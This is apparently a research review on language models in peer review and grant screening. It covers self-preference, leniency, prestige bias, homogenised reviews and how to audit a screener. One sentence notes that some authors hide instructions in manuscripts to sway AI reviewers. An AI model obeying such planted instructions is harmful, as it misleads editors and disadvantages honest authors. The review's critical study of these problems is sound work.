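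Almost all of that fall comes from the LLM-assisted papers, whose bonus dropped from 0.63 to 0.34. The bonus for human papers was about the same by both methods. Most of the original effect therefore probably came from differences between papers, though papers that receive both kinds of review may also be unusual.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the remaining preference to leniency toward weak papers in general. They grouped papers by the score of one randomly chosen human review, then left that review out of the comparison. When that score was 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviews rated the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap almost vanished for better papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the bottom group but only 2.2% of the top one, so a reviewer who is generous to every weak paper will seem to favor LLM-assisted papers.

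Leniency toward papers in the bottom group could account for all of the 0.10-point difference found in the same-paper comparison. About 52% of the LLM-assisted papers were in that group, compared with 27% of the others. If LLM-assisted reviews added 0.45 points there and nothing elsewhere, they would raise scores by an average of 0.23 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.12 for the rest, a difference of 0.11.

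### Weak points in the leniency explanation

If leniency toward weak papers fully explained the interaction, the interaction should disappear among papers of similar quality. Sharma and colleagues reran the regression within each quality group and found an interaction of about 0.1 in the bottom group, 0.5 in the middle and 0.2 at the top. Only the middle estimate was statistically significant. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in their summary that the weaker papers drive the effect.

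However, one reviewer's score is a poor measure of quality. LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, so one that received a 5 is more likely than other papers with that score to have had a generous reviewer. Leniency could then produce an interaction even within the middle group. The same-paper comparison, which is less affected by this problem, gave a difference of +0.08 for papers scored 5 and −0.09 for those scored 6. Neither difference was significant.

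Only 29 LLM-assisted papers were in the top group, so their same-paper difference of +0.37, though as large as the original effect, is far too uncertain to rely on. Among all accepted ICLR papers, the interaction was 0.13, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.39. The interval includes both zero and the 0.38 found for all papers, so the result doesn't show that the effect is absent from accepted papers.

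The same caution applies to the p-value of 0.058. By a rough calculation, the same-paper data are compatible with anything from a slight penalty for LLM-assisted papers to a bonus of about a quarter of a point. Li and colleagues' rephrasing test found an effect of that size, which this study could easily have missed.

The results from the other conferences are also inconclusive. The main text describes them as null, but the appendix reports a significant interaction at NeurIPS 2025 of 0.18 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.031). The estimates for NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2025 and accepted ICLR papers were also positive. Weighted by precision, the four estimates average 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.28. The regressions compare different papers and treat reviews of the same paper as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The estimates still give some reason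 to suspect that good papers get a bonus.

The detector's errors probably make any real effect look smaller than it is. The detector relies on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may miss text from other models and text that an author edited heavily. Many of the papers and reviews labeled "human" must have had some help from a model, which reduces the difference between the groups. The papers it did detect may come from the least careful users.

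LLM-assisted papers are also no longer rare at some venues. Using a different detector, NeurIPS found signs of AI-generated text in every examined section of 28.2% of the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. That figure isn't comparable with the 3% at ICLR, but a study of today's submissions would include many more LLM-assisted papers, and newer models would do the reviewing.

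### Fully generated reviews and compressed scores

An LLM-assisted review combines a model's opinion with a person's. To isolate the model's opinion, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers on its own. They gave it the conference's guidelines and did not tell it to be strict or kind. Its scores averaged between 6 and 7 for almost every quality group.

Compressed scores like these can create false evidence of favouritism. Suppose human reviewers give one paper a 5 and an LLM-assisted paper a 4, and the model gives both a 6.5. The model's score is 1.5 points above the human score for the first paper and 2.5 above it for the second, so the LLM-assisted paper appears to get a one-point bonus even though the model scored both the same. This could explain GPT-4o's apparent bonus of 0.63 points for LLM-assisted papers across ICLR. Among accepted papers, where human reviewers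 scored both kinds about equally, the bonus was close to zero. That result is weak evidence about whether the model prefers LLM-assisted prose, because a model that gives nearly every paper the same score would produce it with or without such a preference.

Leniency varies widely between current models. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers score the same 150 papers, each with a statement that its authors had used no AI. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher. The other two, Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet, did so for 7% to 17%. For comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its 2026 submissions. A journal that switched models without resetting its pass mark could accept far more or far fewer papers than before.

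The models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. Adjusting the pass mark would fix the leniency but not this disagreement.

Generated reviews that people submit as their own are much less lenient than the ones researchers generate in experiments. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that, according to a detector, had one fully human and one fully generated review. The abstract gives the difference as a full point in favor of the generated reviews, but the average scores in the text are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3. Baumann and colleagues' own reviewing agents scored ICLR papers two to three points above the human average. People who submit generated reviews probably ask for harsher ones or choose the score themselves.

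Abdulhai and colleagues also found that generated reviews focused less on clarity than human reviews did, and more on reproducibility and scalability. This is slight evidence against the idea that models put heavy emphasis on good prose, though style can sway a reviewer who doesn't mention it.

### Do models change the outcome?

Early evidence suggested that it does. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of similar papers submitted to ICLR 2024, where only one paper in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. The paper with the AI-assisted review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if its scores were borderline. But reviewers chose whether to use a model, and lenient reviewers may be more likely to use one.

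*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem with an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers to the conference's ban on models or to its limited-use policy. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). In a separate comparison of whole papers, the conference accepted 27.0% of those moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the limited-use policy.

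These figures measure the effect of the policy, which is smaller than the effect of using a model because many reviewers ignored the ban. A detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written in the group under the ban and 35% in the other. So if the policy changed behaviour in only 13% of reviews, the interval for the effect of model use widens to about half a point in either direction. But in a survey after the review process ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of the others said they had used a model. On those figures, the effect would be at most about a tenth of a point.

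The experiment makes it unlikely that permitting limited help has a large effect. It doesn't test for self-preference, because Kim and colleagues did not report results separately for LLM-assisted papers.

Models may have more influence on the final decision. Sharma and colleagues counted 49% of ICLR metareviews in 2025 as LLM-assisted. Papers with an LLM-assisted metareview had 24% higher odds of acceptance than other papers in the same subject area with similar scores and similar disagreement between reviewers. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, this raises the chance to about 55%, the same as adding 0.06 points to its average score.

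A model may not have caused the difference. Area chairs might use one mainly for acceptances, which are easier to summarise, and write their own explanations for rejections. When GPT-4o decided alone from the reviews of 230 ICLR papers, it was much harsher than the chairs. It accepted 44 of the 107 papers that the conference had accepted and none of the others, so it would have rejected 59% of the accepted papers. The same model had been far too generous when it acted as a reviewer.

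### Grant proposals

The best evidence on grants comes from confidential applications at two large US research universities. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained about 4,100 proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), including unsuccessful ones. They estimated model involvement from the words in each abstract, using the same basic method as Sharma and colleagues.

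They then compared each researcher's proposals with that researcher's other proposals, which controls for lasting differences in ability or reputation. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of model involvement was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of NIH funding. There was no significant association at NSF, but that sample was less than half the size and could have missed one of similar size.

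This doesn't show that a model judged the proposals. NIH had banned generative AI from peer review, and the study has no information on how reviewers worked. If the prose made a difference, that may be because human panels liked it. Researchers may also use models more for certain projects, such as safe ones with good preliminary data, which would be more likely to win funding however they were written. Qian and colleagues therefore describe the link as a correlation.

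Qian and colleagues tested whether a model's style alone could explain why proposals with more model involvement resemble recently funded work. They had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, which hardly changed how distinctive the abstracts were, so the ideas in the proposals with more model involvement had probably become more conventional. If panels favour conventional projects, that could explain these proposals' higher success rate without any preference for model-like prose.

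Many successful applicants use language models to write their proposals. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) tracked 68 words and phrases typical of model output across 221,425 funded abstracts. After the release of ChatGPT, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI, while the length of abstracts and sentences barely changed. But the data include no rejected proposals, so they can't show whether such language helped applicants win. Funded abstracts would show the same rise if the words had become equally common in rejected proposals.

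Naser also warns that word counts are an unstable measure. By 2026 the rate had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still climbing at NIH. It may have fallen because researchers were using models less, because newer models used fewer of the telltale words, or because authors had learned to remove them. The same uncertainty affects the word-based methods in the studies of reviews and proposals.

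### Complex writing as a misleading sign of quality

A screener that learned from older manuscripts could be misled by model-like prose even if it has no preference for it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a journal or conference as a rough measure of quality.

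Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without an LLM, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for ICLR 2024 submissions, and it held for promotional language as well as complexity.

A likely reason is that complex academic prose used to take effort and familiarity with a subject, so it was weak evidence of both. A model can now produce such prose for any paper. Among LLM-assisted papers, those with the most complex prose may be the ones whose authors relied on the model most, so the complexity may indicate that less work went into the paper.

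An editor who still treats sophisticated prose as a sign of quality will be too generous to weak LLM-assisted papers. A model trained on decisions from before 2023, when sophisticated prose was a more reliable sign, will make the same mistake. The model's mistake would look like self-preference, but retraining on recent decisions might correct it.

Kusumegi and colleagues can't show that using a model caused any of this, since authors chose whether to use one. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and the most recent preprints had little time to reach publication before the study ended. Penalising complex or model-like writing would be a poor remedy, because it would hurt many sound papers by people who only wanted help with the language. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output the most after adopting models, probably because writing in English had been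 hardest for them.

### Why tests and conferences give different answers

In the controlled tests, a rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.25 to 0.45 points, but human reviewers at ICLR gave LLM-assisted papers nearly a full point less than other papers. These results are compatible because the tests compare two versions of the same paper, while the conference data compare different papers, and a weak paper can gain from a rewrite and still score below average.

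A simple correlation between the amount of AI-generated text in a paper and its review scores can mislead. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), an analysis by the company that sells the detector, reports that papers with more AI-generated text got lower scores, and presents this as the opposite of self-preference. But people wrote or helped to write most of those reviews, and the papers with more AI-generated text were probably weaker. The analysis didn't check how AI-generated reviews scored AI-generated papers.

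Studies of real reviews may also miss the wording that affects current models most. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' paired test, models gave papers lower scores for cautious claims, while how native the English sounded barely affected the scores. Detectors based on typical words don't measure caution, so a study that sorts papers with them could find no preference even if hedged papers were getting lower scores.

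The conference data are the better guide when a person writes a review with a model's help. They suggest that any extra favour to LLM-assisted papers is small, probably less than a quarter of a point at ICLR. The controlled tests are more relevant when a model scores or rejects papers on its own, because nobody adjusts the score before it affects the decision.

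## Other distortions: author prestige, subject matter and uniform judgments

A model's score can also depend on who wrote a paper and what the paper is about. Author identity is easier to study, because researchers can change only the name or university on a paper and compare the scores.

### Two audits of author details

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini copies of ten articles that *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, had published in early 2025. Each copy listed one invented author, who had one of 40 names chosen to suggest a gender and an ethnicity and was affiliated with one of four universities. These were Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states, which kept geography roughly constant. The model scored each paper both as an editor, who could desk-reject it, and as a reviewer, who recommended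 a decision.

Moving an author from Harvard or Stanford to one of the other universities lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised how often the reviewer recommended rejection by half a percentage point, from an average of 6.7%, though this effect was only just significant (p = 0.045). The drop in editor scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

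These were strong papers, and the model never desk-rejected the ones from the physical and social sciences, whoever the author was. A 1% lower score makes no difference to a paper far above the pass mark, but it could decide a borderline case. Howell and colleagues didn't test ordinary submissions, but they expect a larger effect on them.

Overall, women's names lowered the editor's score by only 0.2% and did not significantly change the rejection rate. But relative to men, women's rate of rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this difference remained significant after correction.

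Howell and colleagues also report that showing an author's name and university cut the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. This result is less secure because it depends on only 500 reviews of anonymous copies. By a rough calculation, chance could move the rejection rate in a sample that size by about two points either way.

Before the test of confident and cautious wording, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran an audit with more models and more ordinary papers. Nine models rated 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted, under invented authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. The models gave whole-number scores, so most comparisons were ties. When the scores differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities more often. These are the results for five of the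 models on papers that ICLR had rejected:

| Model | Highly ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

Adding an author from a lower-ranked university also made Gemini reject 17.5% of the papers it would otherwise have accepted, compared with 10.3% when the added author was from a highly ranked one.

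The researchers also calculated a finer score, the probability-weighted average of all the scores a model might have given. On accepted papers, this raised the highly ranked universities' share of wins with Ministral 8B from 4.3% to 68.6%, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret as a hidden bias. But the lower-ranked universities' share also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Excluding ties, the highly ranked universities won 74% of comparisons on whole-number scores and 72% on the finer ones. The preference was no stronger on the finer scores, but rounding had hidden it by producing ties. A journal that ranks papers by fractional scores would be affected more often than one that uses whole numbers.

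Prestige may not explain the whole gap. Several of the lower-ranked universities were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the authors' names matched the country, so the models may have reacted to the country or the names. According to one Gemini review, an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

Some models favoured men's names and others favoured women's. Publication record had a more consistent effect. Every model scored an author with 100 publications at top venues above one with none in at least 20% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. The effect of publication record is most relevant to grant applications, which often include a CV. The models in both audits date from early 2025 or before, so current models may respond differently.

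### Human reviewers and the same details

Human reviewers respond to prestige too. At WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, two of each paper's four reviewers could see who had written it. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) estimates that seeing an author from a top university multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.58, which would raise a 30% chance to about 40%. The multiplier was 1.63 for famous authors and 2.10 for top companies. However, the reviewers who could see names had also seen them when bidding for papers, so the two groups of reviewers may have differed in other ways.

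Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, found a much larger effect with a single finance manuscript by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known young researcher. Reviewers recommended rejection 23% of the time when they saw only Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only his co-author's. Few real submissions involve such an extreme contrast. An experiment on abstracts from several disciplines, reported in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had a weaker result.

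Evidence of gender bias is as mixed for human peer review as it is for language models. *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals* (Fox and Paine, 2019) found that ecology papers whose first author was a woman received slightly worse review scores and were rejected more often after review. Howell and colleagues cite a larger analysis, of 145 journals, that found no systematic disadvantage for women.

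In Howell and colleagues' audit, a less prestigious university multiplied the odds of a recommendation to reject by about 1.08. That effect looks small next to the WSDM figures, but the papers and decisions differed too much for a fair comparison. Nobody has yet given the same manuscripts, with the same changes of author, to both people and models.

### What hiding names achieves

The simplest remedy is to remove the authors' names and affiliations before giving the paper to a model. Howell and colleagues consider this more reliable than telling the model to be fair. A journal can also enforce this more easily with a model than with human reviewers, because it controls what text the model receives.

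But a model may still recognise the work. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers without internet access, although the papers came out after its training data ended. The training data probably included earlier drafts and news coverage. The team had to alter titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers, which a journal could hardly do without changing what it was assessing. A reviewing system that searches the web for related work, as AAAI's does, could also find the paper's preprint.

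Preprints may weaken anonymity for people as well. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 borderline papers at ICLR, where reviewers and area chairs aren't told who the authors are. Among papers with the same review scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted if a preprint had revealed the authors, but only 0.2 points less likely if none had. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, and the study can't show that the chairs saw them, so this evidence is only suggestive.

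Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether chairs had held the less prestigious groups to a higher standard. If so, the papers accepted from those groups should have been better than the others, but they received fewer citations. Prestige itself attracts citations, so the lower counts don't rule out a higher standard. The chairs may have treated a well-known institution as a sign of quality, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent even when the sign is accurate.

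Anonymizing applications is harder in grant review, because many funders want to judge whether the applicants can carry out the project. A funder can hide the applicants' names and universities, but it has to leave their record visible in order to assess it.

### Papers about risks and limitations

Anonymity doesn't help if a model scores a paper lower because of its subject. After comparing human and generated papers, Li and colleagues had a model revise the rejected ones in response to the AI reviews and resubmitted them, up to five times. All the generated papers passed within two revisions, but 5% of the human papers still hadn't passed after five. The low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about bias, risk, adversarial attacks or the limitations of AI systems.

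ICLR's human reviewers had given the papers that never passed about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them. This is weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that models undervalue work that experts consider valuable, because 5 is a middling score and one acceptance in what was probably a group of five is not far from ICLR's usual rate. A more striking result is that revision got nearly every other paper to pass, but not these.

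The models may have given these papers lower scores because of their tone rather than their topic. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract got lower scores, while among the generated papers, whose abstracts stayed positive in tone, those with more of these keywords got higher scores. However, the two sets differed in many other ways. For example, the generated papers reported predicted results.

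This finding fits with the lower scores that models gave to cautious wording. Li and colleagues also cite research showing that models overemphasise limitations that authors admit. A reviewer can take objections directly from a paper about what can go wrong. A paired test could check for this bias by describing the same result once as a method that fails in 30% of cases and once as a method that works in 70%. If the bias is real, a screener at an AI conference would reject more of the papers on how AI systems fail.

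### Reviews and papers that grow more alike

Models also tend to write similar reviews. To measure this, Baumann and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and wording. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. On 60 ICLR papers, human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811. For reviews by AI agents it was 0.882, or 8.7% higher.

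The agents also wrote similar reviews for different papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared for fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 37% more alike than human reviews were. Among the reviews actually submitted to ICLR, fully generated ones were only 4% more alike than the rest, perhaps because reviewers used a variety of models and prompts.

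The similarity scale has no natural unit, so the 8.7% doesn't mean that AI reviews had 8.7% more criticisms in common. The same result could be described as a 38% fall in dissimilarity, from 0.189 to 0.118. Similar text also doesn't always mean similar judgment, since a review that calls a proof valid and one that calls it invalid may use nearly the same words. Similarity can also be appropriate, because two good reviewers who find the same fatal flaw ought to write similar reviews.

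The contrast with human reviews became sharper when Baumann and colleagues kept only the weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't explain the whole result. To find out how much diversity is lost, experts would have to count the distinct valid problems raised in each set of reviews.

The automated rewrites that raised AI reviewers' scores also made papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more alike on the same kind of measure. The increase may reflect shared phrasing more than shared ideas, but authors who want a high score would have a reason to write similarly.

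Some authors have hidden instructions in their manuscripts to make AI reviewers more favourable. Most conferences forbid such instructions and desk-reject papers in which they find them.

### When several venues use the same screener

Uniform judgments matter most when an author submits a rejected paper elsewhere. Suppose an author can try four venues in turn, and each wrongly rejects a good paper 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four reject it in 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of cases. If they all use the same screener and it makes the same error every time, all four reject it in 20% of cases.

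| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good paper rejected by all four venues | 0.16% | 20% |
| Average number of submissions per good paper | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Bad paper accepted somewhere, if each venue wrongly accepts 20% | 59% | 20% |

The false rejection rate at each venue is 20% in both columns, so a venue that checked only its own decisions would not notice the difference. Identical errors also add to the workload, because researchers keep resubmitting good papers that the screener will never pass. But uniform judgments also prevent bad papers from getting accepted through repeated submission.

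Real venues fall somewhere in between. If the four shared a verdict on half of all papers and judged the rest independently, about 10% of the good papers would fail at all four. Human reviewers' errors aren't fully independent either, since reviewers everywhere may resist an unorthodox paper.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each member alone. But in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. The example above assumes that the shared screener is no more accurate than separate ones. A more accurate one would exclude fewer good papers, but it would need an error rate of 0.16% to exclude as few as four independent venues do.

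Publishers could easily end up using the same screener. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems, and Hum already offers the same triage tool through two major submission systems. Different settings at each journal might make the screener's errors less similar across journals, but nobody has published a test of this.

Choosing a different model can also help. The AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* ranked the same papers differently, although some pairs of reviewers agreed much more than others. Using a variety of models need not reduce accuracy, because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes.

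## How to audit a screener against editorial values

An audit compares a screener's output with a standard, which can be the journal's past decisions, its stated criteria, or what later happened to the papers. A screener can do well by one standard and badly by another, so the editors have to choose a standard before testing.

### Past decisions, stated criteria and later outcomes

Past decisions are the easiest standard because the journal already has them, but they reflect more than quality. In *Desk Rejection Decisions* (2026), Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues explain that the *International Journal of Public Health*, which they run, used to publish a fixed number of papers a year, so in some months its editors could send only 3% to 10% of the expected submissions to review. The journal has since moved to open access and dropped the quota. A screener trained on the old decisions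 would reject many papers that the editors would now want reviewed, and testing it against the same decisions would not reveal the problem.

Editors also reject papers that reviewers like. In the cardiology study by Zancanaro and colleagues, the models recommended publishing 8 of the 20 papers that the journal had rejected, and the majority of human reviewers did so for 7 of 16. An audit against past decisions would count all 15 recommendations as errors, although the editor may have had more good papers than space.

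Many weak papers have no informative decision to compare a screener's score with. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a model's first-pass score against the results of peer review and found it better at picking out weak papers than at ranking accepted ones. But the test had to leave out 6,096 of 19,814 submissions, mostly because their authors had withdrawn them before review or an editor had desk-rejected them. A triage tool would handle these kinds of submission most often.

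Later outcomes, such as citations and replications, don't depend on what the editor thought at the time, but they take years to arrive and are hard to interpret for papers the journal rejected. They can also conflict with reviewers' judgments. Baumann and colleagues cite Cortes and Lawrence's finding that reviewers' scores for accepted NeurIPS papers had no correlation with later citations. A screener that reproduced those scores perfectly would not help editors predict which accepted papers other researchers would cite.

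Three invented submissions show how the standards can come apart at a journal that says it values rigour, replications and research from neglected regions:

| Submission | Past decisions | Stated criteria | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful replication of a famous result | Reject | Review | Many citations |
| Striking result from a flawed design | Review | Reject | Fails to replicate |
| Rigorous study of clinics in rural Mozambique | Reject | Review | Few citations |

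A screener that imitates past decisions gets all three wrong by the journal's stated criteria. One that predicts citations gets the replication right but rejects the study from Mozambique. An audit of editorial values should use the stated criteria as its main standard, because they are the only standard the editors deliberately chose. Past decisions can help show whether the editors follow those criteria, and citations can help show whether the criteria pick out work that lasts.

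### Turning values into items

Stated criteria are usually too vague to test. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes a desk rejection as typically one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. In its account, the decision depends on qualities with no objective definition, such as novelty and likely interest. Künzli and colleagues found that the editors of their own journal disagreed largely because they weighted such qualities differently.

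Editors can reduce the vagueness by splitting each value into questions that they answer separately:

| Value | Items to rate |
|---|---|
| Sound | Could this design support the main conclusion? Are the data and analysis adequate? |
| Novel | Has an earlier paper answered the same question? If so, does this one add a stronger test, a new population or a new method? |
| Important | If the conclusion is right, who would act or think differently? Do those people read this journal? |

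Each item needs a short scale, an example paper for each point on it, and a "can't tell" option. The editors then give an overall verdict. If two editors both rate a paper high on soundness and low on novelty, but only one would send it to review, they disagree about what the journal is for. They have to settle that themselves, since no screener could satisfy both.

The journal gives the screener the same questions as the editors. If its soundness ratings match the editors' but its novelty ratings don't, the journal could use it to check soundness only.

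An auditor has to test a screener's overall verdicts as well as its ratings on individual items, because good item ratings don't guarantee good verdicts. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two models each grade AI agents' attempts at open research problems four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual items, at 94.9% compared with 89.7% on one set of criteria. But it gave the same overall grade in all four runs to only 57.7% of submissions, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 86.5%. Claude's few inconsistencies more often fell on the items that decided whether a submission passed.

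### Blind ratings by several editors

The audit starts with at least three editors rating the same submissions without seeing the authors' names, the screener's output or one another's ratings. The auditor then measures how closely the screener agrees with the editors, using the editors' agreement with each other as the benchmark.

Künzli and colleagues measured how often a journal's three chief editors agreed before conferring. One editor handled 30 submissions as usual, while the other two made mock decisions on the same papers without knowing the first editor's decisions. The three editors chose to desk-reject 47%, 80% and 60% of the papers. All three agreed on 13 of the 30, or 43%. If they had rejected papers at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 27%.

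Simple percentages of agreement can flatter a screener. One that rejected every paper would match the strictest editor 80% of the time, while no two of the editors matched each other more than 73% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how far agreement exceeds chance, which is the agreement two judges with the same rejection rates would reach by deciding at random. A screener that rejects everything gets a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The published counts give a κ of 0.47 for one pair of editors and about 0.1 for each of the other two.

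A screener with an average κ of 0.22 would therefore agree with these editors about as well as they agreed with each other. That would mean very little, though a vendor could call it human-level performance. Editors who agree this poorly should make their rating items more precise and rate again before they judge any screener. They also need more papers, because each κ is uncertain by about ±0.3 with 30 papers and by a little over ±0.1 with 200.

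Discussion raised the editors' full agreement to 67%, but by then two of them had read the others' reasons on the disputed papers. An audit needs the ratings from before discussion, because persuasion can make editors agree without making them right. The journal has decided to get a second opinion on papers that an editor wants to send to review. This may spare reviewers some weak papers, but it can't help a good paper that the first editor rejects.

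### Paired tests for style and identity

Even close agreement with the editors doesn't show what a screener is responding to. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) makes this point about two published systems that predict whether a paper will be accepted: their agreement on how papers rank doesn't indicate whether they respond alike when a paragraph changes.

In a paired test, the auditor takes real submissions, makes a second version of each that differs in one feature the journal says should not count, and has the screener score both. These features should include confident wording and the author's university, since both have changed models' scores in earlier tests. The research is the same in both versions, so a consistent difference in scores is a fault in the screener, whatever the editors think of the paper.

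Somebody has to confirm that only the intended feature changed. In the study of paragraph edits, one model rewrote the paragraphs, a second checked them and a third rechecked a sample. The researchers then did their own blind audit and settled the cases where the checkers disagreed.

The auditor should score each version several times, because the same model can give the same text different grades, and then count, for each version, the papers that pass only in that version. Suppose 25 out of 500 papers pass only in the confident version and 10 only in the cautious one. The net effect is 3 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 0.7 to 5.3. With 100 papers and the same percentages, the range would include zero, and the journal might wrongly conclude that wording does not affect its screener. Before they see the result, the editors should decide how large an effect they will tolerate.

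### Seeded errors

In a seeded-error test, the auditor plants known mistakes in papers and counts how many the screener finds. Biswas and colleagues built one, called SPECS, for the AAAI-26 review system. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 make 783 altered copies, each with one planted error. The name comes from the five kinds of error: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. A story error might be a claim that the evidence no longer supports, and an evaluation error might be a missing comparison.

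The full system and GPT-5 with a single prompt then each reviewed every copy. Another model judged whether each review had explicitly identified the planted error, and had to quote the passage that identified it. People checked 40 of these judgments and agreed with 39.

| Kind of error | Altered papers | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
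| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Splitting the work into stages clearly helped. For most kinds of error, the final review caught at least as many as the stage designed to find them, because other stages caught some too. The exception was significance, where the dedicated stage found 82 of the 154 errors but the final review mentioned only 69. When the system combined its findings, it left out some errors it had already detected. An auditor who saw only the final reviews would conclude that the model was poor at spotting these errors, although part of the fault lay in that last step.

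Some of the errors the system missed may not have been worth mentioning. Two people inspected 35 of the planted errors, and both considered 22 serious enough for a reviewer to raise. They agreed on only 3 of the 7 errors in significance and 3 of the 7 in presentation. A journal should have its editors approve every planted error before the test so that it doesn't penalise a screener for ignoring trivial ones.

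Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. An edit to one passage often contradicts the rest of the paper, while authors who make a real mistake tend to write the rest of the paper to fit it, so a paper about a confounded experiment can be consistent from abstract to conclusion. The altered papers had also passed peer review, so they had fewer other weaknesses to distract from the planted error. A model chose the errors, and another model may be good at detecting the kinds of error that models produce. A reviewing model may also have memorized the original version of a published paper.

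Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues fixed some of these problems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a figure from another paper, while a blatant one reversed that paper's conclusion. They also gave the reviewing systems unaltered copies to measure how often the systems raised false alarms, which SPECS did not do. Without that check, a system that complained about everything would get an excellent score. Most systems had a false alarm rate below 10%.

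Their results show why a journal has to test the exact system it plans to use. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A long, detailed prompt raised Gemini's figure to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Two smaller models trained on reviews found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained for. The best result in astrophysics, 70.6%, came from Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. They acknowledge that the errors in their test may not resemble the mix found in real papers, and they left out novelty and significance because these are harder to measure.

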